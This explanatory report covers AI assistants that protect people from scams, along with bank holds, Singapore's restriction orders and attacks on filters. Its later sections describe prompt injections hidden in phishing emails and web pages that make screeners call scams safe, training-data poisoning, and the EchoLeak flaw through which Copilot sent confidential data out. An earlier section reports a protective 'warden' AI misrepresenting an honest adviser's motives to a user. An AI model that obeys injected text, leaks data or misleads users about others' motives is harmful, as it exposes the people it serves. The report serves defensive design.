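Wachowiak and colleagues write that their warden "preserves user autonomy by providing non-binding advice". This is true in the sense that participants could still hire any candidate or buy any fund. The participants without a warden were hardly more autonomous, since a hidden agenda shaped many of their decisions.

Autonomy also depends on whether people can decide for good reasons, and the conversations with an honest assistant show two quite different results. In the file exercise, the warden objected that the assistant was asking for more access than it needed. Users could judge that for themselves, and many found their own solution, such as uploading one file or pasting in the text. They understood why they were sharing less than the assistant had asked for.

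In the hiring exercise, the warden sent the participant a private note questioning the adviser's motives. A participant can't check whether someone is "aiming to unseat your decision", so they would naturally discount what the adviser says, including true statements about the weaker candidate. The adviser was honest but never learned of the accusation, so they couldn't reply to it. A note that misrepresents an adviser's motives comes uncomfortably close to the manipulation the warden is supposed to prevent. Nobody intended the note to mislead, but the participant still made a worse decision because of a false claim from a source they trusted.

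Bad advice from a protective AI could threaten people's freedom in a way that a friend's bad advice doesn't, because a friend advises one person, while an operator's model could make the same mistake with millions. Wachowiak and colleagues themselves warn that a warden might be more suspicious of certain groups or values. If it distrusted every adviser who recommended taking a financial risk, its users as a group would become more cautious without having chosen to.

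An operator can reduce this danger by having the assistant describe what happened and leave out motives. For example, the assistant could say, "She has raised a new concern about Jordan. You could ask her what it is based on." The user can then test the concern, and an honest adviser has a chance to answer.

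## Delaying, blocking or telling someone else

Some victims keep paying despite warnings from people around them. Sun (2025), in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, told Singapore's Parliament about a 64-year-old woman whose online boyfriend claimed to be working on an oil rig and promised to marry her when the project ended. Over about two years, she sent him around S$400,000 for equipment and wages, although her family and the police tried to convince her that he was a scammer. By the time the police succeeded, she had lost the money.

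To protect her in time, somebody would have had to do something she didn't want. The options run roughly from mild to severe:

| Response | What the user can still do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pause before a payment | Continue when the time is up | 30 seconds on Android |
| Held payment | Explain, wait or try another bank | Up to four business days in Britain |
| Alert to a relative | Carry on, but the relative knows | Nobody can take it back |
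| Automatic block | Look for another way to talk or pay | Until someone lifts it |
| Police order | Apply for money to live on | Up to 180 days in Singapore |

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice, without their consent, for their own good. John Stuart Mill opposed it in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. But he thought an official could pull back a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if the man didn't know the danger and there was no time to warn him. Mill argued that this doesn't really restrict the man's liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

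The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this exception into a general distinction. Soft paternalism stops a choice that is uninformed or not voluntary, or delays a choice long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that an informed adult has made freely. Feinberg defended only soft paternalism. Gerald Dworkin went further in his 1972 essay "Paternalism", arguing that sensible people might agree in advance to some limits on their own later choices. He gave the example of Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang.

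Stopping a deceived person looks like soft paternalism. The woman in Singapore wanted to help her fiancé finish a project, and neither existed. But unlike Mill's walker, who hasn't heard that the bridge is unsafe, she had heard the warning many times and rejected it, so one could argue that the decision was her own. If being wrong were enough to make a choice involuntary, the police could stop any investment they thought foolish.

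The best answer is that someone was still lying to her and could explain away each warning as it came, so she wasn't simply wrong. That answer doesn't cover a bad investment that was honestly described, so an operator relying on it needs evidence that someone is deceiving the user, not just that the payment is unwise.

Some payers know what they are doing. A lonely man might say that his online girlfriend is probably not who she claims to be, but that her messages are worth £200 a month to him. Stopping him would be hard paternalism. His bank records may look the same as those of a man who believes every word, so somebody has to ask him what he believes.

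A false positive, such as a flagged payment to a real builder, fits neither category. The customer hasn't been deceived, so soft paternalism justifies only a delay to check for deception.

Sun also gave a reason that isn't paternalistic, which is that families and public funds often have to support victims afterwards. One 33-year-old man who had put S$200,000 into a fake investment tried to borrow more from his parents. Mill would let society consider harm to others, but the same argument would apply to gambling and failing businesses. Harm to others can add to the case for stepping in, but on its own it would permit far too much intervention.

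### Holding a payment

Until recently, a British bank that refused to make a suspicious payment risked breaking its contract with the customer. In 2018, a fraudster claiming to work for the financial regulator and the National Crime Agency persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. A police officer had already warned them of the fraud at their home, according to Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023), but they went to a branch of Barclays anyway. The bank rang Mrs Philipp before each of the two transfers, and she confirmed both.

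She later sued, arguing that Barclays should have refused to pay if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023). Earlier cases had required banks to withhold payment when a customer's agent seemed to be stealing from the account, because a customer doesn't authorise an agent to do that, but Mrs Philipp had given the instruction herself. Unless the contract says otherwise, a bank must carry out a clear instruction promptly, however unwise the payment, and refusing is a breach of duty.

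The ruling settles whether the customer authorised the payment, but not whether she chose it voluntarily in Feinberg's sense. The court left regulators and Parliament to decide who should bear such losses.

Since 30 October 2024, regulations have let British payment firms delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) adds that these grounds need an objective basis in fact. An unusual payment justifies asking questions, but it isn't necessarily suspicious. The firm must tell the customer about the delay, use the time to contact them or someone else who can help, such as the police, and end the delay once it has the information it needs.

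The firm also has to cover interest and charges that the delay directly causes. If a held payment makes a customer late with a credit card bill, the firm pays the late fee. It doesn't have to compensate a customer who missed the chance to buy an investment, so the customer still bears some of the loss when the firm delays a legitimate payment.

The UK Government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* presents the extra time as a way to break the fraudster's influence over the customer. Like Android's 30-second pause, the delay is more likely to work against a fake emergency than a long romance scam. Some firms asked the regulator what to do if they were still suspicious on the fourth day but had learned nothing new. The regulator replied in its guidance that a delay doesn't change the conditions under which a firm can refuse a payment. Firms also pointed out that a customer whose bank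 refuses a payment may make it through another bank.

Nobody has published figures on how well the power works. Blake said for the Treasury in June 2026 that using the power was a matter for payment firms (*Payments*, 2026). The Treasury discusses how effective policy is with the regulator but doesn't collect data on it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Payments*.

American brokers can hold money for much longer, but only for certain clients. Rule 2165 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, covers people aged 65 or over and younger adults whose impairments leave them unable to protect their own interests. A broker who reasonably believes that someone is exploiting such a client may hold a withdrawal for 15 business days. The broker can extend the hold by 10 business days if an internal review supports the suspicion, and by another 30 after reporting the matter to a state authority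 or court, for a total of 55. The British rule doesn't need these extra checks because its limit is so short.

The rule applies from a client's 65th birthday, even if the client has had no mental decline. The broker still needs a reason to suspect exploitation, which keeps the rule from being simple age discrimination. Within two business days, the broker must also notify the client and any "trusted contact" the client has named, except anyone the broker suspects of the exploitation.

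### Telling a relative

In April 2026, the Korean carrier SK Telecom added a feature called Family Care to its A.Dot calling app. When the app detects a suspected phone scam, it immediately alerts up to ten registered guardians by text message or push notification, according to the OECD's *SK Telecom Launches AI-Driven Family Alert System to Prevent Voice Phishing* (2026).

Alerting someone else helps because the scammer isn't talking to that person. Even if a victim obeys a fake prosecutor's order to keep the case secret, her daughter can still knock on the door. The daughter may also know things that aren't in any classifier's data, such as that her mother really is selling a flat. Relatives don't always succeed, though. The woman who paid for the oil rig project ignored her family too.

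False alarms also reach more people this way. In the earlier example, an assistant with a 1% false positive rate gave each user about ten false warnings a year. If each warning also went to ten guardians, they would receive about 100 messages a year about honest calls, each revealing a little about the user's private life.

The greatest danger of alerting someone else is that this person may be the abuser. Suppose a controlling husband sets up his wife's phone and registers himself as the person to alert. An adviser from a domestic abuse charity rings her from a number she hasn't saved. The adviser asks whether she has any money of her own, suggests opening an account her husband can't see, and tells her not to mention the call at home. A stranger who asks about bank accounts and urges secrecy sounds much like a scammer, so the phone alerts the husband. He now knows that she is talking to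 somebody about money, and the operator can't undo that by correcting its model later.

The alerts would also help a son who is taking money from his mother's account, because he would learn from them when an outsider had started asking questions. A romance scammer might persuade his victim to register him as her guardian.

An operator can reduce these risks by letting the user choose guardians in private, reminding her regularly who they are, and letting her remove one without notifying that person. The alert could say only "Please ring your mother", with no transcript or caller's number. Giving the user ten seconds to cancel the alert would protect the woman in the example, but a scammer could tell a victim to cancel it. Including the delay is probably the safer default, because an unnecessary alert may put someone in physical danger. Users who worry more about scammers could turn it off.

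Singapore's police may decide not to restrict a victim's banking if she and a sibling she trusts agree that the sibling will monitor her transactions through a joint account and advise her against further transfers. One member of Parliament suggested letting a trusted friend or relative freeze transactions instead of the police, but Sun replied that the police were best placed to make an objective decision. Leaving the decision to the police provides some check on a relative with motives of their own. But a joint account may still let the sibling take the money, so the police should ask who would gain from the arrangement.

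### From detection to a frozen account

Software can reasonably act on its own when the evidence is close to conclusive. For example, Android hangs up on a fake bank call after the real bank's app confirms that the bank isn't calling. A model's assessment of a conversation is much weaker evidence, but some designers want it to trigger a longer series of actions.

*An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a series of language-model agents for use in South Korea. The first works out whether a scam is under way or has already succeeded. The second warns people and extracts malicious links and phone numbers for security teams to block. If the victim has already paid, the third summarises the emergency call and picks out the account numbers so that police and banks can freeze the money. The fourth helps with the investigation.

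The potential gain is speed. Victims now have to deal with several institutions in turn, and criminals often withdraw the money before a bank freezes the account. Kim and colleagues developed the design with 37 experts, mostly from policing, and trained models on material that included 14,030 real scam calls. They tested the steps separately:

| Model | Accuracy in detecting scam conversations | Score for extracting account numbers | Score for summarising emergency calls |
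|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| EEVE, trained for the task | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| SOLAR, trained for the task | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Llama 8B, trained for the task | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.51 |

A perfect score is 1 in each column. The extraction score combines precision and recall.

The two best detectors were almost useless at finding the account number, and the model that found it well was the worst detector. A police force could use a different model for each step, but it would have to test them together, because a wrong account number could get a stranger's savings frozen. Errors also add up across steps. If three steps are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

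Gemini also labelled 351 of 1,426 honest conversations as scams, while EEVE and SOLAR each mislabelled four. Newer general-purpose models may well do better, but Kim and colleagues designed their system for closed police networks that can't use commercial models. They conclude that people still need to check the extracted details. Their tests used stored data, so they don't show how much money the system would save or how many innocent accounts it would freeze.

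An assistant could prepare the report, show the victim the account number it had found, and send the report to the bank once she confirmed the number. Checking with her before the account is frozen would take a few seconds and catch some of the worst mistakes. This suits a victim who has realised what happened, but someone who still trusts the scammer would refuse to send the report.

### Singapore's restriction orders

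Singapore goes furthest in protecting people who won't accept that they are victims. Its Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, lets the police order banks to restrict a person's accounts. An officer must have reason to believe that the person will transfer money to a scammer, or withdraw or borrow money for a scammer's benefit. The order must also be necessary to protect that person, and the police may use it only as a last resort. The director of the police's Commercial Affairs Department, or a deputy if the director is away, must approve each order.

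The order stops cash machine withdrawals, credit and outgoing transfers, including those made over the counter. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) explains that the order goes by default to the seven banks that hold most consumer deposits, so the victim can't easily switch to another bank. But it doesn't cover cryptocurrency exchanges, remittance companies or e-wallets.

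An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times by up to 30 days each. Meanwhile they try to persuade the victim, often with help from family or a counsellor. After 180 days the order lapses even if the person is still determined to pay, and Sun said that the individual must then be responsible for further payments. The limit fits Feinberg's distinction fairly well, because the longer someone has had to consider the evidence, the harder it is to say that the choice isn't their own.

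The victim can apply to the police for living expenses, and for larger sums with proof such as a medical bill. The victim or a joint account holder can also appeal to the Commissioner of Police, for example by showing that the payee is legitimate or that the victim has accepted other safeguards. The order stays in force during the appeal, and the commissioner's decision is final. The police also issue the orders, so no outside body reviews the evidence under this procedure.

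About 90% of respondents to the government's consultation supported the plan, but a minority objected that it was intrusive and disregarded people's autonomy. Poa (2025), in *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, backed the bill but proposed letting people opt out after a 30-day wait, an in-person request and compulsory counselling. The government didn't adopt this, pointing out that orders are time-limited and used only as a last resort. Poa's version would have respected the choice of people who had thought about the risk beforehand, but a patient scammer could have coached a victim through all three steps.

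The police have used the power much less than the government expected. Sun predicted five to ten orders a month, and *Police can control bank accounts of scam victims in S’pore* (Chua, 2025) reported a later estimate of ten or more. At five a month, the police would have issued about 38 orders by mid-February 2026. They had issued 12, according to *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Shanmugam, 2026). Nine were still in force, and two had reached the limit of five extensions. The police had lifted one after deciding that the person was no longer at risk.

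The low total may mean that officers usually persuade people without an order, or that they are reluctant to use one. When the bill passed, the police weren't tracking how often they tried to persuade victims or how often they succeeded, so the published figures don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show whether the two people whose orders ran out went on to pay. Singapore's scam losses fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, but there were nearly 17,000 cases, so a dozen orders can't explain much of the fall.

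Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved the requests. A less drastic order might have let them spend up to a daily limit or keep paying bills automatically. The government supported that idea, but the banks said it would need significant changes to their systems, so the government decided not to prioritise it. For the same reason, an order also freezes joint accounts that need every holder's approval for a payment, although the ministry considered them less risky and wanted to exempt them. So some of the hardship comes from the banks' software and isn't necessary to protect the victim.

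### Freezing the accounts of suspected scammers

On 9 September 2026, Singapore's Parliament unanimously passed a second law, aimed at accounts that scammers use, according to AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities* (2026). Many of these accounts belong to "mules", people who let criminals use their accounts, sometimes for a fee and sometimes because a scammer has deceived them. Freezing a mule's account is meant to protect other people, so it isn't paternalism. But a deceived mule is also a victim, and the freeze may harm them more than it helps.

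Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, set out the main powers. An account disabling order lets the police shut an account for 30 days and extend that once by up to 30 more. The police need only suspect that someone has used the account, or will use it, for a scam, a lower standard than their older freezing power requires. An order can name an account or set conditions for identifying suspicious ones, so a single order could apply to accounts that no officer has looked at individually. A service limitation order can restrict a suspected mule's access to services such as online banking for up to three years, though first-time mules will generally face one year.

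Several members of Parliament worried about innocent account holders. He Ting Ru (2026), in *Speech by He Ting Ru On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, warned that a frozen account could stop a small business from paying its staff, and asked for yearly figures on orders, errors and appeals. Fadli Fawzi (2026), in *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, wanted banks to release modest sums automatically so that people would not need police permission to buy groceries. He added that the older power has no maximum period and allows no appeal, and that the police reportedly froze more than 15,000 accounts in 2025.

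Goh replied that people under service limitation orders could still use a bank branch and receive their salaries. People with disabled accounts could ask the police for a reasonable amount to live on. From October, local banks would also offer a basic account to nearly every citizen or permanent resident who had lost one. Goh promised details of the appeal process before the orders came into use, but agreed only to consider publishing the figures.

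These safeguards have a gap: an innocent customer could lose an account without knowing about the information behind the decision or having any way to correct it. The police can share a suspect's details with banks and phone companies, and won't tell the suspect, since that might alert a real criminal. A company may then voluntarily disable the account for up to 30 days, with protection from civil claims if it acts carefully and in good faith. The company itself decides whether to reopen the account.

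The law also lets computer programs issue some directions to online services, such as orders to block a website. Goh said the police had received only six requests to reconsider more than 70,000 website-blocking directions in 2026. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because scammers are unlikely to ask for a review and an honest owner abroad might not know about the block. Goh promised human checks of low-confidence cases and audits of blocked sites, which would give much better evidence of the error rate if the sites were chosen at random.

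### Conditions for overriding someone

The cost formula used to set alarm thresholds isn't enough to justify a freeze. Suppose freezing someone's accounts for six months would cost a customer who wasn't being scammed £5,000 and save a real victim £40,000. The formula would allow a freeze whenever the probability of a scam exceeded 5,000 ÷ 45,000, or about 11%. At that probability, eight out of nine people whose accounts were frozen would lose access to their money for nothing. Even if freezes reduced total losses, the savings would go to someone else. A short hold can rest on reasonable suspicion, but a long freeze should require specific evidence that a deceiver exists, such as a payee account that the police have linked to other victims.

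The purpose of a delay should determine how long it lasts. If the bank needs to ring the customer and check the payee, a day may be enough. Each extension should require new evidence or a realistic plan to persuade the person, as well as continuing suspicion. Otherwise, a delay meant to check whether the choice is voluntary gradually becomes a refusal to accept it.

A person should review any decision to block a user's access to money or tell a third party about them, and should speak to the user first unless the money would be lost in the meantime. The reviewer needs the power to reject the software's recommendation and enough time to assess each case, because an officer who has 30 seconds to approve each freeze adds very little to the software's decision.

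Someone outside the body that made the decision should review appeals and answer them by a deadline. In Singapore, one member proposed both requirements for the 2026 law. Goh's concern that scammers will coach people through appeals is reasonable, so the reviewer should question people who appeal carefully, but an independent reviewer can do that too. Money for food, rent and medicine should be available from the first day, without an appeal.

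Overriding someone is much easier to defend if they consented in advance. Singapore's banks already offer Money Lock, which lets customers set aside savings that nobody can transfer digitally. *Philipp* allows something similar in Britain, because a bank and its customer can agree that the bank will refuse suspicious payments. Marta could instruct her bank to hold any transfer above £2,000 to a new payee for two days and to tell her sister about it. If cancelling that instruction took a week, a scammer who frightened her one afternoon couldn't get her to cancel it that day, but she could still change her mind.

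That would be close to what Odysseus did, since she would have chosen the limit herself while nobody was deceiving her. A clause in a bank's standard terms wouldn't be close to it, because few customers read those terms and the bank would have chosen the amount and the delay.

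## Withstanding scammers who adapt

In the rental test by Xu and colleagues, all nine scams that Claude Sonnet 4.6 let pass were of one type, in which a real employee of the letting company has no control over that flat. A scammer who noticed this could get past the model 15% of the time instead of 4% by using only that type, without writing a better script. The test used fixed scripts, so it couldn't capture this kind of adaptation.

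Scammers see which messages get replies and drop the ones that don't, so the scams that reach a classifier next month depend partly on what it blocks this month. Its accuracy on last year's scams shows how well it would do if scammers didn't adapt, which overstates the protection it will give once they do.

### The game between filter and sender

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which the two sides take turns:

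1. A naive Bayes filter learns from ordinary mail.
2. The spammer looks for the cheapest disguise. Suppose a message has odds of 8 to 1 of being spam, and the filter blocks anything above 1 to 1. If words such as "agenda" are half as common in spam as in honest mail, each one that the spammer adds halves the odds. Four of them bring the odds down to 0.5 to 1, and the message gets through.
3. The spammer decides whether the disguise is worth the trouble. In the experiment, each added word cost 1 unit and each delivered spam earned 20, so the spammer would add up to 20 words.
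4. The filter adjusts. For each message that arrives, it works out which spams the spammer would have disguised to look like this, and adds their probabilities to the chance that the message is spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the undisguised spams, and all 481 once the spammer added words. The adjusted filter missed 93 of the spams with added words. It also raised no false alarms, compared with two for the ordinary filter, because its design assumed that spammers would disguise their mail, which let it accept legitimate messages that looked a bit like spam. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the adjusted filter missed 164 spams and the ordinary one missed 408.

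That recovery depends on generous assumptions. The filter was given exact information about how the spammer chose a disguise and what the spammer gave up to use it, and the spammer didn't know that the filter had adjusted. When the researchers let the game continue, it never settled. The filter learned to treat the added words as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once the words no longer indicated spam, the spammer used them again. An operator can probably weaken this cycle by keeping old attacks in the training data instead of training only on the latest mail.

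The paper's most useful idea is that disguising a message can make it less effective. A spammer won't alter an advert so much that it stops selling the product. A scammer can easily reword a message, but must eventually ask for money and provide somewhere to send it. Evidence that scammers can't easily change should stay useful for longer.

### Disguising the message

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much a spammer must disguise a message to get it past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then added words typical of legitimate mail to spam that the filters blocked. In ordinary use, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

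| | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Added words that got half the blocked spam through, with no access to the filter | 112 | 149 |
| The same, after sending the filter many test messages | 29 | 9 |

The filter that was more accurate on test messages was also easier to fool. It gave some words very large weights, which helped it sort ordinary mail but let a few well-chosen words outweigh everything else. A buyer who compared the two filters on past spam would have picked the one that an attacker could beat with nine words.

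Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. Their attacks initially cut the amount of spam that two filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much as they had originally. Retraining works if the operator can do it faster than spammers can find new words. An assistant that waits for victims' reports will often retrain on a script that scammers have already abandoned.

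These filters are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. But disguising words is still common. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, September 2026) describes phishing emails that used invisible characters to break up words so that filters wouldn't recognise them. Microsoft's detections of this trick rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026). These counts include only messages that Microsoft detected, so they don't show how many got past a filter. Once somebody has noticed the trick, the defence is simple, because software can remove invisible characters before it classifies the text.

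Language models depend less on particular words. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and Berger, 2026) tested nine of them on real scams and found that they handled unfamiliar scams better than a smaller classifier trained for the task. But they can still be sensitive to wording. Chan and Chan cite work by Chang and colleagues in which small, targeted edits made language models misclassify many more scam messages.

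### Corrupting what the filter learns

An attacker can also damage the filter instead of changing the scam. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did this to SpamBayes, a popular free spam filter, by sending it emails filled with ordinary English words. The filter correctly learned from these emails as spam, and so came to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When 101 such emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. The attack was larger than 1% suggests, because each email was very long. At 2% of messages, the attack emails contained more than six times as many words as all the others combined.

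A more targeted version could make the filter hide one particular honest email. For example, a contractor might send spam full of a competitor's name and products so that the filter would hide the competitor's bid. The targeted version worked 90% of the time when the attacker had good information about the email.

Nelson and colleagues proposed that a filter test each message's effect before learning from it, and discard any message that made the filter worse at sorting mail already known to be legitimate. In a small trial, the test caught every bulk attack email and wrongly rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the targeted attack because the damage affected an email that hadn't arrived yet.

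Scammers can probably attack a modern assistant most easily through its report button. Someone with a few hundred accounts could report a debt charity's number as a scam, or tap "Not a scam" on their own calls. An operator can limit how much any group of linked accounts influences the model, and give more weight to reports that a bank has confirmed. The operator can also test each new version on a fixed set of honest and fraudulent conversations before releasing it, though a targeted attack could evade that test too.

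### Changing channel, slowing down and switching off

A scammer who can't get past a screener may switch to another channel. In ETNews' *[ET시론] 우회하는 보이스피싱, 대응 고삐를 늦출 수 없다* (2026), the head of the Korea Internet & Security Agency writes that when the authorities block calls, scammers move to texts, and when they block texts, scammers move to social media. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how much fraud moves this way, but the pattern is a good reason to be cautious when a phone company announces a fall in scam calls.

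If an assistant reads texts but not WhatsApp, its last chance to help is when a stranger asks to move the conversation to WhatsApp. Many honest people ask that too, so the request alone justifies at most a mild warning. The payment is a better place to catch these scams, because a bank transfer has to go through the victim's bank, whichever app the scammer used.

Scammers can also adapt by drawing out the conversation. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) presents a detector that keeps a summary of the conversation so far, which lets it connect a request with promises made much earlier. Its test set includes 18 scam conversations written by ChatGPT to be especially hard, in which the scammer may hold back any obvious request until the victim trusts them. Courting one victim for three months used to leave a scammer less time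 for others, but a scammer who uses a language model to write the messages can court hundreds at once. An operator therefore can't count on the time a long scam takes to deter scammers.

Finally, scammers can persuade the victim to turn the protection off. There seems to be little published evidence on how often they ask for this, but the request would fit the scripts in which a fake prosecutor already controls whom the victim may talk to. Android defends against this kind of coaching by preventing users from turning off its malware scanner during a call with someone outside their contacts. A screening assistant could likewise stay on during such calls and let the user switch it off at any other time. The poisoning attack on SpamBayes suggests that scammers could also cause so many false alarms that people disable the filter without being asked.

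### Hidden instructions for the screener

Screeners that use language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, unlike filters that count words. The model receives its operator's instructions and the scammer's message as text in the same prompt, and it may follow an instruction in the message. The scammer can hide the instruction from the person being scammed, for instance by making it the same colour as the background.

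Attackers have started hiding instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign in which the security company Barracuda found emails with an ordinary lure for the human reader and hidden text for the AI that summarises the inbox. The hidden text could make the summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. In another example, an invoice contained instructions for the AI to add a false "priority action" that changed a supplier's payment details. An assistant that people trust to protect them could therefore pass the scam on to them.

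It isn't clear how common this is. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the first case it had seen of someone using prompt injection to get past an AI that reviews adverts. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google found 32% more malicious injections on websites in February 2026 than in November 2025, but neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

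The best measurements of how well scam detectors resist these attacks come from Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*. They took 25 real phishing websites that four language models had all correctly identified, and made 225 altered pages by adding hidden or inconspicuous instructions. An attack counted as successful if the model called the page safe, refused to answer or gave an answer that the software couldn't process. They then added defences: a prompt that marked the page as untrusted, a list of well-known companies' real web addresses, and a check on the format of the answer. The table also shows how often each setup wrongly flagged honest websites, measured on 250 obscure ones.

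| Model | Successful attacks, simple prompt | Successful attacks, with defences | Honest sites flagged, simple prompt | Honest sites flagged, with defences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The defences helped every model, but they also made Gemma, the lightweight one, flag a quarter of the legitimate sites. That is worrying for assistants that run on phones, which have to use even smaller models. The most effective attacks misled the models by presenting the page as part of a university course or a company's security training, rather than by giving orders.

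GPT-5 with defences failed only five times (0.3%) on 2,000 simpler pages that the researchers built themselves, which shows how much a result can depend on the test. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may resist better. But the attack messages were also fixed, so an attacker who kept revising them against the defended system might do better than these figures suggest.

### When the assistant can send data out

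If a scammer fools a screener that can only give verdicts, the result is a missed scam. If the screener can also send data out, it may expose the private messages it was supposed to protect.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, had a flaw of this kind. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could exploit it with a single email to an employee. The email contained instructions worded as an ordinary business request, which got it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the company's own files and follow the instructions in it. Its answer would then contain confidential details in a form that the employee's software automatically sent to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

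Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it in May. Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, in the critical range.

Copilot isn't a scam detector, but the attack on it needed only text from a stranger, access to private information and a way for data to leave. Any screening assistant reads text from strangers, and one that reads whole conversations also has access to private information, but its designer can still build it without a way for data to leave.

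### Limiting what a fooled screener can do

The safest screener can only flag messages. It reads each message and returns a score and a reason from a fixed list, such as "asks for gift cards" or "claims to be your bank". It can't open links, send messages or search other files. If a scammer fools it, the user gets no warning, which is little worse than having no assistant as long as the user doesn't assume that unflagged messages are safe. The list is fixed because a model that writes its own explanations could be tricked into telling the user that a sender is genuine. Prewritten reasons are less specific than free text, but they can still name the suspicious request.

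The operator also has to decide what happens when the screener gives no usable answer. Some of the successful attacks in *Clouding the Mirror* made the model refuse or garble its output. If the software treats an unusable answer as suspicious, those attacks trigger the alarm they were meant to avoid. Honest messages will sometimes cause unusable answers too, so the operator needs to measure how many extra false alarms this rule creates.

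Some assistants need to act, for instance by asking a bank to hold a payment. The operator can separate the model that reads messages from the software that acts. The reading model has no tools and passes on only a verdict in a fixed format. A second program, which never receives the scammer's text, uses the verdict to decide what to do. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside text apart from trusted material and giving an assistant only the access its task requires. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and for changes to suppliers' details.

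Separation doesn't correct a wrong verdict, and some verdicts have to include details from the message. The South Korean proposal for a chain of AI agents includes one that picks out account numbers so that the police and banks can freeze the accounts. A scammer could plant an innocent person's account number in the conversation, and the agent might accurately pass it on. The police or bank would need separate evidence that the money went to that account before freezing it.

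### Making evasion expensive

Several kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one. If three independent checks each miss 30% of scams, only 2.7% get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If a scammer learns to beat one check every time, 9% get through. These figures don't hold if all three checks analyze the same text, since rewording the message may defeat them all. Combining a text classifier with a bank's record of the receiving account is therefore better than adding a second text classifier, because rewriting a message doesn't change the account's history.

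Evading some detectors also limits the damage a criminal can do. For example, the detector for hijacked work accounts checks how many people receive an email. A criminal can avoid attention by writing to five people instead of 500, but then only five people are at risk.

Limits on testing make a disguise harder to find. Lowd and Meek's quicker method used 3,000 to 4,300 test messages, and the one that found the best words used more than 60,000. If an operator allowed each account 100 verdicts a day, 4,000 tests would take one account 40 days, but 40 accounts could finish in a day, so the limit has to cover groups of accounts that seem to belong together. Adding random errors to the verdicts helps much less, because the attacker can repeat each test and average the results, and the errors also hurt honest users.

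No such limit works when the processing happens on the phone. A scammer can rehearse a script all day on a handset like the victim's without the operator knowing. This is a drawback of the design that protects privacy best. An operator can partly compensate with checks that a scammer can't rehearse against on their own handset, such as the bank's assessment of the payee.

The operator can also shorten the time a disguise works. A system that looks up confirmed scams can add a new one the same day, while a model on a phone has to wait for an update, which some owners delay for weeks. Even a fast update can't start until somebody recognises the new scam, so the operator needs people to look for scams the model missed as well as review its alarms.

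### One screener for everyone

If most people use the same screener, a disguise that gets past it works against all of them. Lowd and Meek argue that sending 100,000 test emails is reasonable for a spammer who wants to reach 10 million people, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. They are reasoning from incentives and didn't measure how spammers choose their targets.

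Suppose, for illustration, that finding a way past a screener costs a scammer £50,000, and that each user this exposes is worth 5p on average. If one screener had 10 million users, beating it would bring in £500,000. If those users were split evenly among 20 unrelated screeners, beating one would bring in only £25,000, less than it cost.

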